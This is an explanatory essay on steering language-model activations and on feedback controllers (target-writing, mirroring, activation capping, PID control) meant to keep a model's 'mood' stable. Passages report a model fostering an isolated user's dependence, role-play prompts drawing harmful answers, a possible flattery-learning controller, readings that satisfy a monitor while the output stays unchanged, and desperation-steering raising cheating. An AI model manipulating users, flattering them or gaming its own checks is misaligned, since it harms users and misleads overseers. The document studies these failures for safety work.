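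*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes a simple way to test what remains after an injection ends. Llama responded twice in a conversation between friends, with steering on neither response, only the first, only the second, or both. Comparing the second responses in the first two conditions isolates the effect of the earlier steering. To test a mood reset, a researcher would need to extend this design to many more turns and vary whether the old reply and its cache entries stayed.

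### Writing to a target instead of adding

A fixed vector pushes the model by the same amount whether or not it is already in the intended state. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues compared this with two methods that check the activation first. They used a unit vector v̂ that points from dismissive towards compassionate text. A token with activation h has position ρ = h · v̂ along this direction, and a classifier provides a boundary c between the two kinds of text.

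The first method adds the same vector to every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here v has the same direction as v̂ and is as long as the average gap between dismissive and compassionate text. The second method moves tokens below the boundary to a target t:

h′ = h + (t − ρ)v̂ if ρ < c

The third, called mirroring, moves each of those tokens to the other side of the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(c − ρ)v̂ if ρ < c

When α is 1, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below. Both checking methods leave tokens at or above the boundary unchanged.

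The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive and tested whether steering could restore compassion. Another model scored compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers separately measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Condition | Compassion | Coherence | Compassion when steering only the reply | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
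| Ordinary compassionate prompt | 81 | 94 | Not applicable | 82.2 (unsteered model) |
| Dismissive prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 | Not applicable | Not reported |
| Fixed addition | 78 | 87 | 62 | About 75 |
| Writing to a target | 75 | 91 | 62 | 78.3 |
| Mirroring | 71 | 95 | 62 | 82.1 |

The checking methods slightly reduced compassion but improved coherence and knowledge, and they added almost no processing time. All three methods were much less effective when they left the prompt tokens unchanged. A mood system that writes only to the reply, so that it can read the user's words cleanly, might lose effectiveness in a similar way.

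The researchers then ran 40 conversations of ten turns with each method. A second copy of the model played a distressed user seeking support, while the assistant kept the dismissive system prompt. The assistant's replies stayed compassionate with all three methods. With fixed addition, coherence fell over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 by turn 9. Repetition rose less with the target method and stayed stable with mirroring.

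This is good evidence that checking the activation first can reduce the damage from continuous steering. The activations also stayed much closer to those of ordinary compassionate replies than they did with fixed addition. But these results don't show that the methods would stabilize a mood, because the target level of compassion never depended on an earlier reading.

The boundary also needs careful calibration. In a parallel test with honesty, many neutral tokens in Llama fell below the boundary, so the target method changed text that needed no correction, and MMLU accuracy fell to 65.8. A mood system with a misplaced boundary could keep writing a mood into neutral conversations. The word "target" can also mislead, since the compassion target was 24 standard deviations above the average for compassionate replies. Those standard deviations came from whole-reply averages, which vary less than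 individual tokens, but the target is still not a typical compassionate value.

### When a target freezes the mood

A mood encoder would probably need to work in both directions, so that it could make the model more or less cheerful. Suppose the designer scales the direction so that a projection of −0.5 corresponds to a mood of −0.5. A two-sided version would set every token's projection to the stored mood:

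h′ = h + (m − ρ)v̂

If the decoder reads the same projection after this write, it always returns m. The mood update is then

m(next) = m + λ(m − m) = m

The mood never changes, whether the user apologizes or becomes abusive. In practice, the scales might not match exactly. If the decoder reads 0.1 too low and the update rate is 0.3, the mood falls by 0.03 each turn, going from 0 to −0.6 after 20 turns.

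A partial write avoids the complete freeze. If the encoder closes a fraction k of the gap between the conversation's signal and the stored mood, the reading and the update become

r = (1 − k)s + km

m(next) = m + λ(1 − k)(s − m)

With k at 0.5 and the update rate at 0.3, a mood keeps 85% of its value after a neutral turn. An additive loop with a gain of 0.5 fades at the same rate but eventually doubles a steady signal. With the partial target, the mood settles at the signal's level. A partial target can therefore make a mood last without amplifying it through self-reading, though the reply and cache could still add feedback.

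Applying the target in only one direction can let the mood rise but not fall. If the encoder raises tokens below the stored mood and leaves the others alone, the reading can never be lower than the stored mood.

Variation between tokens makes this worse. Suppose half the tokens in a neutral conversation have a projection of −0.4 and half have 0.4. If the mood starts at 0, the encoder raises the lower half to 0, so the average reading becomes 0.2. The mood then rises, and the encoder raises the lower half further, until the mood reaches 0.4. A rule that only lowers projections would take the mood in the same conversation to −0.4.

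Reading ρ before changing it avoids direct self-reading, as long as the system doesn't write at any earlier layer. The encoder has to calculate the unchanged value anyway, so reading it adds almost no computation.

### Activation capping

A clip limits the stored number, but a conversation can also put the model into an extreme state without any injection. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change in a model's persona, the character it presents. They asked three models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, poet and ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the models' default assistant character. The difference is the Assistant Axis, and a low value on it means the model is less like its usual assistant.

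The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B gradually encouraged an isolated user to rely on it and promised to be with them forever.

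This drift may depend more on the latest user message than on earlier turns. The meaning of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. If moods behaved similarly, a change of subject would remove much of a bad mood. But user messages also respond to the model's earlier replies, and consecutive messages tend to resemble each other, so the result doesn't rule out feedback through the text.

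In another case study, a model playing an illegal information broker moved back towards its usual persona without an added stabilizer, after the user asked several ordinary how-to questions. It had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but after this shift it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the trials.

To prevent the drift, the researchers used activation capping. Despite its name, the main version sets a floor:

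h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged. Replacing min with max makes τ the highest value allowed instead.

The best setting placed τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of default and role-playing replies. The researchers had to apply the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested capping on 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

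They also replayed the case studies with capping. Qwen still offered the isolated user emotional support but encouraged contact with other people. The replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how the user would have responded to the better advice. The main conversation experiments also relied on simulated users, and the three models were not the most capable available at the time.

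In a mood loop, capping could limit an extreme state whether it came from an injected vector, the old wording or the cache. Its side effects depend on the threshold, τ. The chosen value was close to the average for the default assistant, so capping probably changed many ordinary activations as well as extreme ones. A valence floor at the model's usual mood would remove most low moods, while a lower floor would preserve mild ones but might allow more harmful behaviour.

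Capping can also prevent the decoder from detecting a problem. Suppose the floor is −0.3 and a hostile conversation would otherwise give a reading of −0.8. A decoder that reads after the cap records −0.3, even if other parts of the model's state still reflect the hostility. Reading before the first capped layer would avoid this direct effect. Lu and colleagues didn't store their measurements or use them to set later steering, so their experiment doesn't test either decoder position in a mood loop.

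### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers often stabilize a system by measuring the error, which is the difference between the desired value and the actual one, and using it to calculate a correction. A common controller combines three terms:

correction = K_p · e + K_i · (sum of past errors) + K_d · (e − previous e)

The proportional term responds to the present error e, the integral term to accumulated error, and the derivative term to how quickly the error is changing. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of each response.

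Decay corrects the mood by −δm, which makes it proportional control with a target of zero. It can reduce the effect of a constant offset but not remove it. In the earlier table, at a gain of 0.9, decay brought the resting mood from −1.00 to −0.23.

An integral term would keep increasing the correction until the mood returned to neutral, but it would also do this when the user really was hostile. Suppose the gain is 0.5, the update rate is 0.3 and the decay is 0.1, and each update also subtracts 5% of the sum of all past and present moods. A user is hostile for ten turns, with a signal of −0.5, and then neutral.

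| Turn | Mood with decay only | Mood with the integral term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| 10, the last hostile turn | −0.57 | −0.20 |
| 13 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 16 | −0.10 | 0.34 |

With the integral term, the mood starts to recover while the user is still hostile. After the hostility ends, the accumulated correction continues to raise the mood, which overshoots, and the assistant becomes cheerful for no reason in the conversation. A derivative term with a strength of 0.2 would reduce the peak only from 0.34 to 0.31 in this example. It would also react to noise in the decoder's readings, which could make the mood less steady.

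The choice of target therefore matters as much as the controller. If the target is neutral, the controller treats every lasting mood as an error. A target equal to the stored mood would help the model express that mood but wouldn't correct the stored value if it had drifted. To remove only feedback drift, the controller would need a separate estimate of the mood the conversation justifies.

### Tests of feedback controllers

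Nguyen and colleagues tested all three terms in language models in 2025. Their controller acts across layers within one pass, using the average difference between two sets of training texts, so it doesn't respond to what a user has said over several turns.

In their experiments, as expected, the integral term made the average error settle near zero instead of levelling off above zero, but the error first overshot by a large amount. The derivative term reduced this overshoot. Their proof shows that the integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that steering can affect.

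With the full controller steering against toxic language, a classifier marked 0.51% of Gemma 2 2B's outputs as toxic, compared with 4.17% without steering and 0.68% with the best method that lacked the integral and derivative terms. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.72%, 5.80% and 1.21%. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. The improvement over the best simpler method was small in Gemma, given the variation between runs. Strong integral control could make results worse when the proportional term was small, although a little derivative control helped.

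*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) proves that a controller with proportional and integral terms is stable within a stated range of gains if the model's response to steering is linear, and that the integral term reduces the remaining offset. The mood loop equation is also linear, so similar reasoning should apply. But the stability guarantee could fail if strong moods have a higher gain than mild ones.

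Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a feedback controller to steer models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. At each step, the controller compared the arm's height or speed with a target and adjusted ten neurons. It weighted the proportional, integral and derivative terms by 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and kept the resulting signal between 0 and 20 because stronger steering damaged performance.

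Across four sets of simulated tasks, the unsteered model succeeded 71.37% of the time. Strong fixed steering reduced this to 27.37% when used to raise the arm and to 1.8% when used to speed it up. With the controller, the success rates were 71% and 72.5%, respectively.

These figures overstate how well the controller worked, because it hardly changed the movement in those tasks. The arm's average speed was about 14 cm/s with or without the controller, although the target was 30 cm/s. Weak fixed steering for speed also kept success at about 72%. In a second set of tasks, which gives better evidence, the controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, and success rose from 40% to 45.8%. Strong fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but reduced success to 14.9%.

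The researchers also trained a controller by rewarding it for both steering and completing the task. Its success rates in the first four task sets were 73.88% for height and 76.12% for speed. They had to train it separately for each task, and the reward for success may have taught it to improve task performance in ways unrelated to the intended steering. A mood controller trained to keep users satisfied could similarly learn to flatter them.

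Limiting the correction is a useful precaution for a mood system, but it doesn't stop error from accumulating. If the correction is at its limit and the mood is still too low, the integral term can keep growing. The controller may then hold the correction at its limit for many turns after conditions improve. Limiting the accumulated total as well would reduce this problem.

The robot controller also had the advantage of measuring the arm's actual height and speed. A mood decoder often reads the same activations that the controller changes, so the controller could make the reading reach its target without changing the reply in the intended way.

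*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives a possible example. Its controller repeatedly adjusted a model's activations towards a different persona, but the model's text mostly kept the original one. A fixed injection produced fluent text in the target persona with a push of 23.7 units per step, smaller than the controller's average of 35.5. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two methods pushed in different directions and differed in other ways.

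Neither the 2025 language-model controller nor the 2026 robot controller has been tested on mood across conversation turns. Such a test would need a measurement outside the controlled activations, such as a separate model's rating of each finished reply. That rating could still miss a change in mood, since steering Claude towards desperation increased cheating without leaving obvious emotion in the text.
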